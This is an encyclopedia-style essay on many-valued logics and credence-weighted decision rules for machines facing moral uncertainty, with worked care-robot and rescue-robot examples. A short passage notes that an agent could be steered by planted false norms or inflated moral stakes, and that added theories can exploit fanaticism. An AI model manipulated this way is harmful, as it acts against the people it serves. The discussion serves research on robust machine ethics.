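# Many-Valued and Paraconsistent Logics for Machines Reasoning under Moral Uncertainty

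## Moral uncertainty, vagueness and conflict

In a many-valued logic, a statement can have a status other than true or false, such as neither, both, or true to some degree. A paraconsistent logic is one without explosion, the rule of classical logic by which a contradiction entails every statement. Researchers have proposed both kinds of logic as ways for a machine to reason about right and wrong when its moral instructions do not settle what to do. The main alternatives are deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, and methods that weigh moral theories by how probable each one seems.

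Moral instructions can fail to settle what to do for several reasons. In moral uncertainty, the machine or its builders do not know which moral view is right. In moral indeterminacy, they are sure of the view, but one of its words, such as "promise" or "harm", has no clear application to the case. In norm conflict, every norm is clear, but the situation makes it impossible to obey them all. Designers need to distinguish these problems, all of which people tend to call "uncertainty", because the remedies differ. Better evidence or argument can reduce moral uncertainty, but it cannot settle a borderline case where there is no further fact to learn. A machine with no moral doubts can still hold two norms that it cannot obey together.

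### Telling the situations apart

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* defines moral uncertainty as uncertainty about fundamental moral principles rather than about morally relevant facts. Whether lobsters feel pain is a question of fact, and a cook who knew the answer could still be morally uncertain about whether their pain matters. The usual way to express such uncertainty is to give each competing moral theory a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The AI Safety Book's *Moral Uncertainty* gives a common reason for building moral uncertainty into machines: an overconfident system could do things that people find reprehensible.

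In work on AI, a credence sometimes represents something other than an agent's own uncertainty. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, treat it mainly as a stand-in for the share of a population that endorses a theory, so an even split of opinion gives each of two theories 0.5, even if nobody in the population is in doubt. The arithmetic is the same as when an agent averages over its own doubts out of caution, but the justification is different because averaging other people's convictions is closer to holding a vote.

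Moral indeterminacy is the absence of any settled fact about what is right. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, traces it to several sources. The plainest is a vague word in a moral rule. If killing an innocent person is wrong, then borderline cases of killing, innocence or personhood produce borderline wrongs. Vagueness also enters through promises, laws and contracts. A plumber who has agreed to install a water main safely has a duty as vague as the word "safely", even if the moral rule that agreements should be kept is precise. Indeterminacy can also come from the way values combine. Suppose you have goods to give to either an arts charity or a homeless charity. You might know exactly how much good each would do with them, and there might still be no fact about how much art is worth one person's night of shelter.

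Williams thinks that denying that morality is ever indeterminate has serious drawbacks. Taking a drop of blood from someone may be perfectly all right and taking all of it is not, yet no single drop seems to mark the point where it becomes wrong. Anyone who denies indeterminacy has to explain why that appearance is misleading in every such series.

Norm conflict has a simpler structure. *Moral Dilemmas*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes cases in which an agent ought to do each of two things and can do either, but cannot do both. In one example, a defence lawyer must keep a client's disclosures confidential and must also be candid with the court, and the client commits perjury. Neither duty need be vague, and the lawyer need not doubt either of them. The two rules are also consistent, at least in the sense proposed by the philosopher Ruth Marcus, who counts a set of rules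 as consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. A world where clients never lie under oath meets that condition for the lawyer's rules. A programmer who checked the rules for consistency in this sense would therefore pass them, and the conflict would appear only when a client committed perjury.

Ranking norms in advance resolves some conflicts, but not those in which a single norm supports incompatible actions. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp tells a mother to choose which of her two children will live, and says that both will die if she refuses. Her duty to protect her children applies equally to both, so no ranking of norms helps her choose between them.

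Conflict and uncertainty can also occur together, as when one duty outweighs another but the agent cannot tell which. If genuine dilemmas exist, there are also conflicts in which neither duty outweighs the other. Philosophers disagree about whether such dilemmas exist, and more examples will not settle the question, since we would expect agents to sometimes fail to see which duty wins whether or not they do.

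### Two promises to Mary

Williams illustrates the difference between uncertainty and indeterminacy with a pair of cases about a vote. In the first, which comes from Michael Smith and Frank Jackson, you are fairly sure that you promised to vote for Mary as party president, but you have since learned that Fred has much better policies. The conversation took place a while ago, at a lively party. You certainly led Mary to believe that she had your support. There is a fact about whether you actually promised it, but you can't remember for certain.

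In the second case, you remember every word, but the words were ambiguous and you were drunk enough that your ability to make a binding promise was borderline. You made a borderline promise, and you know everything there is to know about it.

The first case is doubt about a fact, so strictly speaking it is not moral uncertainty in the sense above. But as with moral uncertainty, one answer is correct and you do not know it, which is what matters for the comparison. Williams asks whether the second case is really the same as the first. If it is, indeterminacy needs no special theory, because you ought to treat a borderline promise the same way you ought to treat a bad memory.

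The answer seems to be no. Someone who has forgotten can wonder, look for witnesses, and hope, but none of that seems to make sense for someone who knows there is nothing to find out. The best-known opposing view is Timothy Williamson's epistemicism, which holds that vague words have sharp boundaries we cannot locate. On that view, there is an exact point at which your words at the party would have stopped being a promise. You cannot know where it lies because it depends on how the whole community uses the word "promise", and small shifts in usage would have moved it, so any guess near the line could easily have been false.

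Williams objects that Williamson's explanation of our ignorance does not work for moral words. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a twin Earth where people use "permissible" much as we do, to guide action and to praise and blame, except that their usage tracks Kant's categorical imperative and ours tracks consequences. Visitors from Earth would think that the twins disagreed with them about what is permissible, not that they were talking about something else. If that is right, the word keeps its reference even when usage changes a great deal, so its boundary does not move in the way Williamson's explanation requires. The argument seems stronger for "permissible" than for "promise", since it is easy to believe that a community with other customs has a slightly different institution of promising. Williams's preferred version of the reduction drops the shifting boundaries and treats indeterminacy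 as a basic feature of the world. People can still be uncertain about it in the ordinary way, as they might be about whether floods will stop the trains tomorrow.

Ruth Chang's work on hard choices raises a different difficulty. You might be torn between the two charities discussed earlier and permitted to give to either. If this is ordinary uncertainty, and probabilities are the right model of it, the two gifts must have exactly equal expected value. One extra penny for the arts should then settle the matter, but it leaves you as torn as before. So the reduction looks doubtful, at least for clashing values.

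Even if vagueness can be reduced to uncertainty, the advice can depend on whether that uncertainty is about facts or morality. Suppose an outcome is worth 1 if some vague condition holds and 0 if it does not, the case is borderline, and the alternative is worth 0.8. If you treat the vagueness as doubt about a fact and split your credence evenly, the borderline outcome has an expected value of 0.5, so you should take the alternative. If you treat it as doubt about morality, Williams holds that it has no place in the calculation. On his view, the outcome is worth either 1 or 0 and you cannot tell which, so you cannot tell what you ought to do. Theorists who also average over moral theories, using what they call expected choiceworthiness, would get 0.5 in both cases.

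Williams leaves the question of the reduction open. Whatever the answer, distinguishing the two cases is useful in practice for a machine. A robot that records 0.5 for both loses the information that asking another guest from the party would help in the first case but not in the second.

The line between indeterminacy and conflict is also disputed. In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Williams follows John Broome in arguing that a conflict between values is a case of indeterminacy. Let *x* be an action's score on one value, *y* its score on the other, and *wx* + (1 − *w*)*y* its overall value, where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. Setting *w* at 0 or 1 is plainly wrong, but within some range no weight is determinately correct. If some weights in that range favour the arts charity and others the homeless charity, it is indeterminate which gift is better. The formula suits values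 that come in amounts, but the lawyer's two duties have no obvious scores, so conflicts of that kind still need separate treatment.

### Logics and decision rules

A logic determines which conclusions follow from which premises. To pick an option, an agent also needs a decision rule, which it applies to whatever conclusions, scores and credences it has. It is easy to overlook this and expect the logic alone to determine the choice.

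Jackson's example of a physician called Jill shows why logic alone cannot decide what to do under uncertainty. Jill can prescribe a safe drug that will relieve her patient's skin complaint without curing it. She also has two other drugs, one a complete cure and the other fatal, but she cannot tell which is which. She knows that the safe drug is not the best treatment, yet she should obviously prescribe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns a value of 90 to relief, 100 to the cure and −100 to death. If each risky drug is equally likely to cure or kill, its expected value is 0, compared with 90 for the safe drug. Both the values and the rule for averaging them come from outside the logic.

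An agent still needs a rule for deciding what to do, whichever logic it uses. Some philosophers, including Derek Parfit, think that a borderline statement is neither true nor false; others think that it is both. Suppose it is borderline, for each of two options, whether that option is permissible. On the "neither" view, it is not true that either option is permissible or that either is impermissible. An agent who does only what is truly permissible will then do neither, while an agent who avoids only what is truly impermissible may do either. On the "both" view, the first agent may do either and the second will do neither. Williams recommends pairing each view with the rule that leaves the agent something to do, on the ground that nobody can follow the advice "do neither".

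That repair has a drawback, as Williams admits. If you have promised to bring something blue and have only a blue spoon and a fork between blue and green, surely you should bring the spoon. But both repaired packages also permit the fork. A theory with degrees of truth can rank the spoon higher, which is why Williams rates that approach highest among the non-classical ones, though it too needs a rule telling the agent to take the option with the highest degree.

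Some recent engineering work explicitly separates the two jobs. In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026), a logic determines which norms apply, given what the agent believes, and an optimisation step then searches for the action with the smallest weighted total of violations. *MET* (2026), a method for moral reasoning by language models in several languages, instead uses a prompt that lets the model choose its decision rule from a list: committing to one moral framework, comparing several without merging them, following the most probable theory, maximising expected value, or taking the least harmful outcome.

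A logic may still be useful when a decision rule makes the choice. Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2017), in *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty*, argue that some reasoning has to happen before probabilistic reasoning can begin. A probabilistic model needs a fixed list of propositions, an account of which depend on which, probabilities for them, and an assumption that these relations will not change. An agent whose norms change, or that is still working out what its instructions mean, may have none of these. They seem right that this reasoning comes first. That is a reason to give the agent a logic as well as a decision rule, but it doesn't show that the logic can make the choice.

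### A care robot and a refused dose

An invented case combines moral uncertainty, vagueness and conflict. A care robot looks after a patient at home, and the patient refuses to take a medicine. The robot has three options, and two moral theories score them as follows.

| Option | Welfare theory (credence 0.45) | Autonomy theory (credence 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| A: give the medicine covertly | 10 | −20 |
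| B: accept the refusal | 0 | 10 |
| C: accept the refusal and call the doctor | 7 | 6 |

The scores assume that a point means the same amount in both columns, which many philosophers would dispute. The robot also has three norms:

- N1: protect the patient's health.
- N2: do not override a refusal.
- N3: tell no one, as the patient asked.

If the doctor can be reached, calling is a way to look after the patient's health without forcing the dose, but it breaks N3. If the doctor cannot be reached, N1 requires the dose and N2 forbids it. The credences represent moral uncertainty, and the clash between N1 and N2 is a norm conflict. The word "refusal" introduces indeterminacy. A patient who pushes the cup away while half asleep may or may not have refused, and a perfect recording of the scene would not settle the question.

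Tools for such a robot can differ in how much work they require, how they handle conflicting norms, and how easily someone can exploit them. The work includes what people have to write down, such as the six scores in the table, and what the machine has to compute. Szabo and Modgil illustrate the computation with their own rescue robot, which is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade and can deal with only one of two fires. One fire threatens a room with an unconscious patient, and the other threatens a stock of insulin that many diabetics may need if the blockade lasts. A rule to go where someone is in immediate danger takes little computation to apply. In one logic that suits such rules, inference time grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. Predicting consequences takes a lot of computation because the possible actions multiply and other agents interfere, and a small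 robot in a hurry may well misjudge how long the blockade will last. Szabo and Modgil acknowledge that others dispute whether rule-based ethics requires so little computation.

The important question about conflict is what the tool returns once the doctor is out of reach. It might return nothing. It might conclude that everything is obligatory, including actions unrelated to the medicine. Or it might contain the conflict between N1 and N2 and keep reasoning sensibly about whether to keep the patient's secret.

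An agent can be exploited if someone who controls the offers, norms or claims that reach it can steer it to a result that is bad by its own standards. Chang's example of how this could happen also applies to the charities. Suppose an agent regards neither the arts gift nor the homeless gift as better, and an extra penny does not change that. If it is offered a choice between the arts gift plus a penny and the homeless gift, it may permissibly choose the homeless gift. If it is then offered a swap for the arts gift without the penny, it may permissibly accept. It ends up with the arts gift but without the penny it could have had, though neither choice was a mistake on its own. As a remedy, Chang and Williams both hold that an agent that settles such a case one way has bound itself to settle similar cases the same way. Planting a false norm or claiming enormous moral stakes would be a cruder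 attack, and perhaps a more likely one.

Most AI systems of 2026 are language models, which do not produce their answers by consulting a table of norms and credences. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) describes the prevailing agent design as one where a language model is in control, calling tools and coordinating other agents, with no formal guarantee of compliance. In such a system, formal methods would mostly act as planners, checkers or advisers around the model. ShieldAgent, for example, already turns safety policies into probabilistic logical rules and checks an agent's sequence of actions against them. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) uses a deontic logic with exceptions to constrain a planner of physical movements in simulation.

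Developers also handle conflicts in ordinary prose. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company's published rules for its models give each instruction a level of authority, and the higher level prevails in a conflict. The company says it writes rules because intelligence alone does not determine which ethical trade-offs to make. In the October version of the rules, OpenAI (2025) described some harmful requests as "a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm", which is close to the conflict between N2 and N1. It instructed the model to obey such requests unless they fell into specific categories that called for a refusal or a safer reply.

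## Weighing moral theories by credence

The standard way to act under moral uncertainty is to take an average. Each theory assigns every option a choiceworthiness, a number for how strongly the theory favours it. The agent multiplies each number by its credence in the theory, adds up the products for each option and picks the option with the highest total. Any logic of moral reasoning has to improve on this approach, which takes one line to state:

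EC(*a*) = *C*(*T*₁) × *CW*₁(*a*) + *C*(*T*₂) × *CW*₂(*a*) + …

Here *C*(*T*₁) is the credence in the first theory, *CW*₁(*a*) is the choiceworthiness of option *a* on that theory, and EC(*a*) is the option's expected choiceworthiness. The credences add up to 1.

For the care robot, with credence 0.45 in the welfare theory and 0.55 in the autonomy theory, the totals are:

- A, give the medicine covertly: 0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × (−20) = −6.5
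- B, accept the refusal: 0.45 × 0 + 0.55 × 10 = 5.5
- C, accept the refusal and call the doctor: 0.45 × 7 + 0.55 × 6 = 6.45

So the robot calls the doctor, although neither theory ranks that option first. Calling falls 3 points short of the best option on the welfare theory and 4 points short on the autonomy theory. Simply accepting the refusal falls 10 points short on the welfare theory, and covert dosing falls 30 points short on the autonomy theory.

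MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend the rule by analogy with ordinary uncertainty. Decision theorists already average over what they don't know about the world, whether the unknown fact belongs to biology or to some other subject, so it would be arbitrary to switch methods only when the unknown is a moral claim. By the same analogy, if imprecise credences force a departure from averaging in ordinary cases, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord would accept the same departure in moral ones.

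### Following the most probable theory

A simpler rule, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to follow whichever theory has the highest credence. Under this rule, the care robot would accept the refusal and do nothing more about it (option B). The rule is attractive because it needs no numbers beyond the credences.

Its worst problem is that the answer depends on how finely you divide the theories. Suppose the robot's designers notice that the autonomy theory comes in two versions, which disagree about patients who have signed advance directives but agree about this patient. Each version gets credence 0.275. The welfare theory, still at 0.45, is now the favourite, so the robot slips the medicine into the patient's tea, even though nobody has changed their mind about anything relevant to the case. Expected choiceworthiness stays the same, because the credences of the two versions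 still add up to 0.55.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman tried to repair the rule by counting two theories as one if the agent is certain she will never face a case where they differ on what to do. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the example of Tracy, who has credence 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. The versions differ in a few rare cases, so the repair does not merge them. Utilitarianism is therefore still the theory Tracy has most credence in, and she has to follow it even though she is 98% sure it is false, and even when all the other theories forbid what it recommends.

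One could instead choose the option most likely to be right. That rule gives the same answer however you divide the theories, but it ignores how bad a mistake would be. In another of their cases, a doctor, Susan, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. Giving Anne the whole vial produces 50 units of welfare for her, giving it all to Charlotte produces 100 for her, and splitting it produces 49 for each. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts as much as human welfare and that it counts for nothing. Splitting the drug is certainly wrong, since on each view another option is slightly better. But its expected choiceworthiness is 73.5, against 50 for either alternative, and choosing either of those would seem reckless.

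Gustafsson later argued in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that the rule can also prescribe a series of choices with lower expected moral value than the opposite series, according to every theory in which the agent has any credence. He made the same objection to several other rules that avoid comparing values across theories, including the Borda rule and variance normalisation, both explained below.

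### Whether moral doubt should count

Some philosophers reject weighing moral theories by credence. Williams holds that doubt about morality should not affect the calculation (see the previous section), and Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman take a similar position. On their view, you ought to do whatever the correct moral theory requires. If dosing a patient covertly is wrong, it is no less wrong because the designers have a credence of 0.45 in a theory that favours it.

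MacAskill and colleagues answer that "ought" has two senses here. Susan certainly ought not to split the drug in one sense, because both of her theories forbid it, but she clearly ought to in another. The senses must be different, since concluding that she should split the drug gives her no reason to revise her credence in either theory. Andrew Sepielli and others take the second "ought" to be about rationality, or what it makes sense to do given your beliefs and your wish to avoid serious wrongdoing.

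In a stronger version of the case, Susan can pay $5 for a letter from her future self, who will have thought hard about chimpanzees and will explain her conclusions. Buying the letter seems sensible. Yet on either theory, the best course is to give the drug to the right patient and keep the $5, so no first-order moral theory can explain why she should buy the letter.

Weatherson also objects that an agent who hedges in this way is a fetishist, who cares about rightness as such when a good person would care about things like people's welfare and keeping promises. Defenders of hedging can reply that a good person cares about both. Suppose you must press one of two buttons, and you know only that one theory permits pressing either and another permits pressing only the left. You should obviously press the left one, and your only reason is a concern for doing what is right.

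The reply seems correct, and it is stronger for machines than for people. An engineer cannot program a robot to do whatever the correct theory requires, because nobody can tell the robot which theory that is. But the reply shows only that it makes sense to ask how to act when credence is divided among theories. Expected choiceworthiness needs further support, and the main doubt concerns the numbers it uses.

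### Scores without a common scale

Averaging scores across theories assumes that the size of the gaps between scores is meaningful within each theory, so that one option can beat another by twice as much as it beats a third. It also assumes that a one-point gap is equally important in every theory.

Many theories meet the first condition because preferences about risk reveal the size of the differences in value between outcomes. For example, if a utilitarian is indifferent between saving one person for certain and an even chance of saving two people or none, then the difference in value between saving two and saving one must equal the difference between saving one and saving nobody.

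The second condition is harder to meet. A rights-based theory forbids killing one person to save fifty, and utilitarianism requires it. It is hard to say whether more is at stake according to the first theory or the second. John Broome called this problem "devastating" for accounts of this kind, and Derek Parfit called it "fatal".

In the care robot example, multiplying all the welfare scores by a positive number *k* changes nothing within the welfare theory, which still ranks the options in the same order with gaps in the same proportions. But B has the highest expected choiceworthiness if *k* is below about 0.70, C if *k* is between 0.70 and about 10.6, and A if *k* is higher. The choice therefore depends on an exchange rate that neither theory supplies. It is some comfort that C wins over a wide range, but a designer has no guarantee of such a range in other cases.

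MacAskill and colleagues argue that comparisons across theories are often meaningful. Susan's two views, for instance, agree about the value of human welfare, which can serve as a common unit. When no such unit exists, they recommend variance normalisation, which gives every theory the same spread. From each score you subtract the theory's average over the available options, then divide by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its scores vary. The welfare scores have a mean of 5.67 and a standard deviation of 4.19. The autonomy scores have a mean of −1.33 and a standard deviation of 13.30. The results are:

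| Option | Welfare, normalised | Autonomy, normalised | Total weighted by credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: give the medicine covertly | 1.03 | −1.40 | −0.31 |
| B: accept the refusal | −1.35 | 0.85 | −0.14 |
| C: accept the refusal and call the doctor | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

C wins again, as it would for any value of *k*, because normalising cancels the multiplication. Normalising is meant to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever units its supporters use.

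The drawback is that the result now depends on which options are included. For example, we could add the option of giving a lethal overdose, which the welfare theory scores at −300 and the autonomy theory at −20. No theory recommends it, but it stretches the welfare scale so much that the differences between the other three options almost vanish. The normalised totals become 0.87 for B and 0.73 for C, so the robot no longer calls the doctor. Plain expected choiceworthiness would not change for B and C, because their original scores stay the same.

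Kyle Bogosian suggested measuring the spread over a representative set of actions instead of the available options. This would solve the problem if there were a way to tell which actions are representative. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, found it difficult to choose such a set and went back to using the available options.

### Theories that only rank, permit or forbid

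Some theories rank options without providing meaningful gaps between them. MacAskill and colleagues give Kant's ethics as a plausible example. It ranks murder below lying and lying below failing to help someone in need, but the sizes of those two gaps can't be meaningfully compared. For theories like this, they borrow a voting method called the Borda rule. An option's score on a theory is the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it, and the agent weights these scores by credence as before.

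They use the case of a judge, Julia, who is confident that a defendant is innocent but knows that a crowd outside will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She can convict, call a retrial or acquit. She has credence 0.35 in a utilitarian theory that ranks the options convict, retrial, acquit. She has credence 0.34 in common-sense morality, which ranks them retrial, acquit, convict, and 0.31 in a deontological theory (one based on duties), which ranks them acquit, retrial, convict. Under My Favourite Theory she should convict, although theories with a combined credence of 0.65 rank conviction last. The Borda totals are −0.60 for convicting, 0.68 for a retrial and −0.08 for acquitting, so under the Borda rule she should call a retrial.

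The rule does less well with the care robot. The welfare theory ranks the options A, C, B and the autonomy theory ranks them B, C, A. C scores 0 on both, while B's total is 0.2 and A's is −0.2, so the robot accepts the refusal without calling anyone. The ranks don't show that calling the doctor is nearly as good as the best option on both theories. When two theories rank three options in opposite orders, the rule always picks the more probable theory's top option.

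Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, raises the deeper objection that the Borda rule seems to implicitly turn rankings into quantities. Scores of 2, 0 and −2 treat the step from first place to second as equal to the step from second to third, but a theory that only ranks options provides no basis for treating them as equal.

Other theories only sort options into permissible and impermissible. MacAskill and colleagues are inclined to use the Borda rule for these too. If the autonomy theory forbids A and permits B and C, its scores are −2, 1 and 1. Combined with the welfare ranking, these scores give totals of −0.2 for A, −0.35 for B and 0.55 for C. The robot now calls the doctor, because the autonomy theory no longer ranks B above C and the welfare theory ranks C higher.

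An agent may have credence in all these kinds of theory at once. Bogosian's procedure, which Takeshita and colleagues later programmed, first merges the theories that share a scale into a single theory. It then gives Borda scores to theories that only rank options, divides every theory's scores by their standard deviation, and averages the scores, weighted by credence.

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's moral parliament replaces most of this arithmetic with an imagined negotiation. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain and vote. In the robot's parliament of 100 seats, the 55 autonomy delegates could outvote the rest and impose B. To avoid this, Bostrom and Ord have the delegates believe that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, although in fact the option with the most votes always wins.

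Both parties have reason to compromise when faced with that lottery. If everyone votes for their favourite, the autonomy delegates expect 0.45 × (−20) + 0.55 × 10 = −3.5 by their own theory's scores, whereas C would give them 6. The welfare delegates expect 4.5, and C would give them 7. All 100 delegates should therefore agree to call the doctor. The parliament needs no common scale, because each delegate compares options only by a single theory's scores. However, a programmer would have to specify how delegates bargain when several compromises are available.

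### Fanaticism

Extreme scores can also dominate expected choiceworthiness. The care robot might give credence 0.01 to a third theory, on which secretly medicating the sick is tremendously important. This theory scores A at 2000 and the other two options at 0. The robot scales its other credences down to 0.4455 and 0.5445 so that all three sum to 1. Expected choiceworthiness is then about 13.6 for A, 6.4 for C and 5.4 for B, so the robot medicates the patient covertly because of a theory it considers 99% likely to be false.

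This is fanaticism, and lowering the credence does not prevent it. At a credence of 0.01, any score above about 1,280 is enough for A to win. At one in a million, a score of about 13 million would be enough. This matters if outsiders can influence the list of theories.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) defines the problem mathematically. An aggregation rule is *k*-fanatical if, for any set of theories and any set of options, it is possible to add new theories, with a total credence of at most *k*, that override the original theories' ranking of the options and settle the ranking by themselves. This must be possible in every case, because a theory with credence 0.01 can decide the outcome without fanaticism when it breaks an exact tie between two others. The paper proves that expected choiceworthiness is fanatical for every *k*, however small.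 Maximin, the cautious rule of judging each option by its worst score on any theory, is also fanatical for every *k*, because one sufficiently pessimistic theory can control it.

They illustrate the proof with a firefighting robot that has time to attend to only one of two rooms. A collapsed person is visible in the right room. The left room may contain four residents or none, with equal probability, so going there saves two people on average. Utilitarianism, with credence 0.99, scores the left room −1 and the right room −2. A deontological theory, with credence 0.01, scores the left room −10,000 and the right room −1,000, because it treats rescuing a person in plain danger as close to an absolute duty. The expected scores are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right.

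Their milder remedy is a trimmed mean. For each option, the agent discards the highest and lowest scores, up to a credence of *k* at each end, and averages the rest. With *k* at 0.1, the care robot discards the score of 2000 and again chooses to call the doctor. They proved that no group of theories with a total credence up to *k* can dominate the result, but a group with slightly more can. The drawback is that the agent ignores an improbable theory exactly when its scores are most extreme. With *k* at 0.1, if an option is catastrophic under a theory with credence 0.05, the trimmed mean discards that score.

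Their other remedy is to choose the option with the highest median score, where half of the credence lies on either side. They proved that this rule is never fanatical, but it is also almost insensitive to stakes. The autonomy theory has more than half of the robot's credence, so each option's median score is its autonomy score: −20 for A, 10 for B and 6 for C. The robot chooses B, as it would under My Favourite Theory. In general, a theory with credence above 0.5 overrides all the others, however high the stakes are according to them. Szabo and colleagues accept that this may be a serious drawback and expect a moderate amount of trimming to be the best compromise.

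Another solution is variance normalisation, which turns the third theory's scores into 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, and would do so even if the 2000 were 2 billion. C then wins with a total of 0.43. This is legitimate if the theories share no scale, because the 2000 is then an arbitrary choice of units and the robot loses no information by discarding it. But Szabo and colleagues assume that the scores are already on a common scale, in which case the 2000 shows how much is at stake according to the theory. They mention the absolute legal ban on torture as an example of a norm whose extreme weight nobody should normalise away.

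### Implementations

Researchers have built several of these rules into working systems, mostly small ones. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. They replaced the single reward with one choiceworthiness function per theory and tested the agents on small grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for some number of people and the agent can divert it towards someone else or do nothing.

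One of their methods, Nash voting, resembles a parliament. Each theory has its own learning program, which casts votes for or against each action from a limited budget. When there was only one decision to make, each program did best by using its whole budget, so the theory with the higher credence won no matter how many people were on the track. Nash voting became somewhat more sensitive to the number of people when the programs faced two dilemmas in a row and didn't know the stakes of the second in advance. In another version, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. Utilitarianism ranks pushing first and deontology ranks doing nothing first, so diverting the trolley is the natural compromise. Nash voting essentially never chose to divert it unless the programs had trained without knowing which opposing theory they would face,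 and then it sometimes did. Bostrom and Ord's lottery relies on the same effect, since a majority that is unsure of winning has a reason to bargain.

Their other method applied variance normalisation to each theory's estimate of an action's long-run value. It found the compromise when the credences were close, and it responded to the number of people at risk. It failed when they added a "doomsday" action that harms a great many people. Neither theory ever favours that action, but adding it often switched the choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, for the same reason that the overdose changed the care robot's choice.

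Ecoffet and Lehman connect these failures to Arrow's theorem, which concerns two properties that seem desirable in any voting rule. The first is that the rule never chooses an option when every voter prefers the same alternative to it. The second is that adding an option that does not win never changes which of the others wins. Arrow proved that no deterministic rule based on rankings has both properties, unless it always follows the same voter. Variance normalisation has the first but not the second. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, but have not proved, that Nash voting has the second but not the first.

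Takeshita and colleagues trained three copies of DeBERTa, a language model that is small by present standards, on crowdworkers' judgements about utilitarianism, duties and virtues, and combined the outputs with equal credences. On a separate test of common-sense morality, the combination was right 82.3% of the time, while the three models scored 76.5%, 71.5% and 77.1% separately. The gain is clear, but combining several imperfect classifiers usually improves accuracy whatever they classify, so it is little evidence about moral uncertainty in particular. The utilitarian data also did not fully reflect utilitarianism, because the crowdworkers had rated only the well-being of the person described, not that of everyone affected.

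Three doctoral students in philosophy also compared the combined system with Delphi, an earlier model trained on common-sense judgements. They agreed with the combined system on 14 of 16 pairs of actions and with Delphi on 13. All three thought neither system would help an expert deliberate, and two thought the same for non-experts, because neither system gives reasons. The researchers had hoped that showing each theory's verdict would serve as an explanation, but the students were not satisfied with a utilitarian verdict without a utilitarian argument.

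*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that uses neither credences nor a common scale. It compares whole policies, which specify what to do in every situation that might arise. For each possible outcome of a policy, the planner checks whether there would be grounds for regret in hindsight. There are grounds under a given theory if, by that theory's standards, another policy led to a better outcome and was also the better bet at the time. The planner counts these grounds for regret, weights them by the probability of the outcome, and picks the policy with the lowest total. Designers can treat the theories as equals or rank them, in which case grounds under a higher-ranked theory can block those under a lower-ranked one.

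The test case was Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. The next delivery is 200 minutes away. In every ten minutes without insulin, Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying and Carla a 0.1 chance. When the researchers ranked a theory that counts only Hal's welfare equally with one that counts only Carla's, the planner had Hal steal the insulin, with a complaint total of 0.109. Adding a theory that forbids all theft raised the total to 0.237 but did not change the decision. When they replaced that theory with one that allows theft with compensation, the total was 0.147 and Hal left as much money as he could. He stayed at home only when they ranked Carla's welfare above his.

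This planner can only rank one theory above another or treat them as equals, so a designer who finds autonomy slightly more plausible than welfare cannot specify how small the difference is. The planner also seems to share a weakness of My Favourite Theory. It counts complaints separately for each theory, so listing one theory twice under different names would double that theory's complaints.

Szabo and Modgil keep the credences but let them vary from one option to another. Their rescue robot, choosing between the insulin and the unconscious patient, cannot always predict consequences reliably, so they reduce its credence in a theory only for options where the theory's score depends on such predictions. They then rescale the credences for each option to add up to 1.

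This can lead the robot to choose an action that scores lower on every theory it considers. In one version, the robot has credence 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which scores every action by calculating its consequences, and 0.4 in a two-level theory, which uses rules where it has them and calculation elsewhere. The insulin scores 1 under act utilitarianism and 4 under the two-level theory, both by calculation. The patient scores 0 under act utilitarianism, by calculation, and 3 under the two-level theory, by a rule about saving lives. For the insulin, both credences shrink tenfold because both scores rest on calculation, and rescaling restores them to 0.6 and 0.4. The total is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. For the patient, only the credence in act utilitarianism shrinks, so the rescaled credences are about 0.13 and 0.87. The total is 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3, or about 2.61, so the robot goes to the patient.

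The robot has violated the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if every theory ranks one option above another, the combined ranking must too. Szabo and Modgil prove that a class of methods can violate it once credences depend on context in this way. They regard this as a form of Simpson's paradox rather than a defect. In the classic example, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a smaller share of women than of men overall, although four of its six largest departments admitted a larger share of women. Women had applied more often to the departments that were hardest to get into.

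The comparison with Berkeley seems instead to favor siding with the two theories against the combined total, since its usual lesson is that the departments' figures were the ones to trust and the overall figure was misleading. The robot's decision also depends on where each theory sets its zero point, which ought not to matter. If you take one point off both of the two-level theory's scores, the insulin still leads by the same margin on that theory. But the totals become 1.8 for the insulin and about 1.74 for the patient, so the robot switches to the insulin. With ordinary credences, adding a constant to a theory's scores or subtracting one can never change the decision. Letting credences vary by option therefore requires theories to share a zero point as well as a unit, which makes comparing them harder. A designer could avoid this by leaving the credences alone and treating the doubt about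 the blockade as doubt about a fact, which each theory's score for the insulin could reflect.

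## Deontic logic and conflicting obligations

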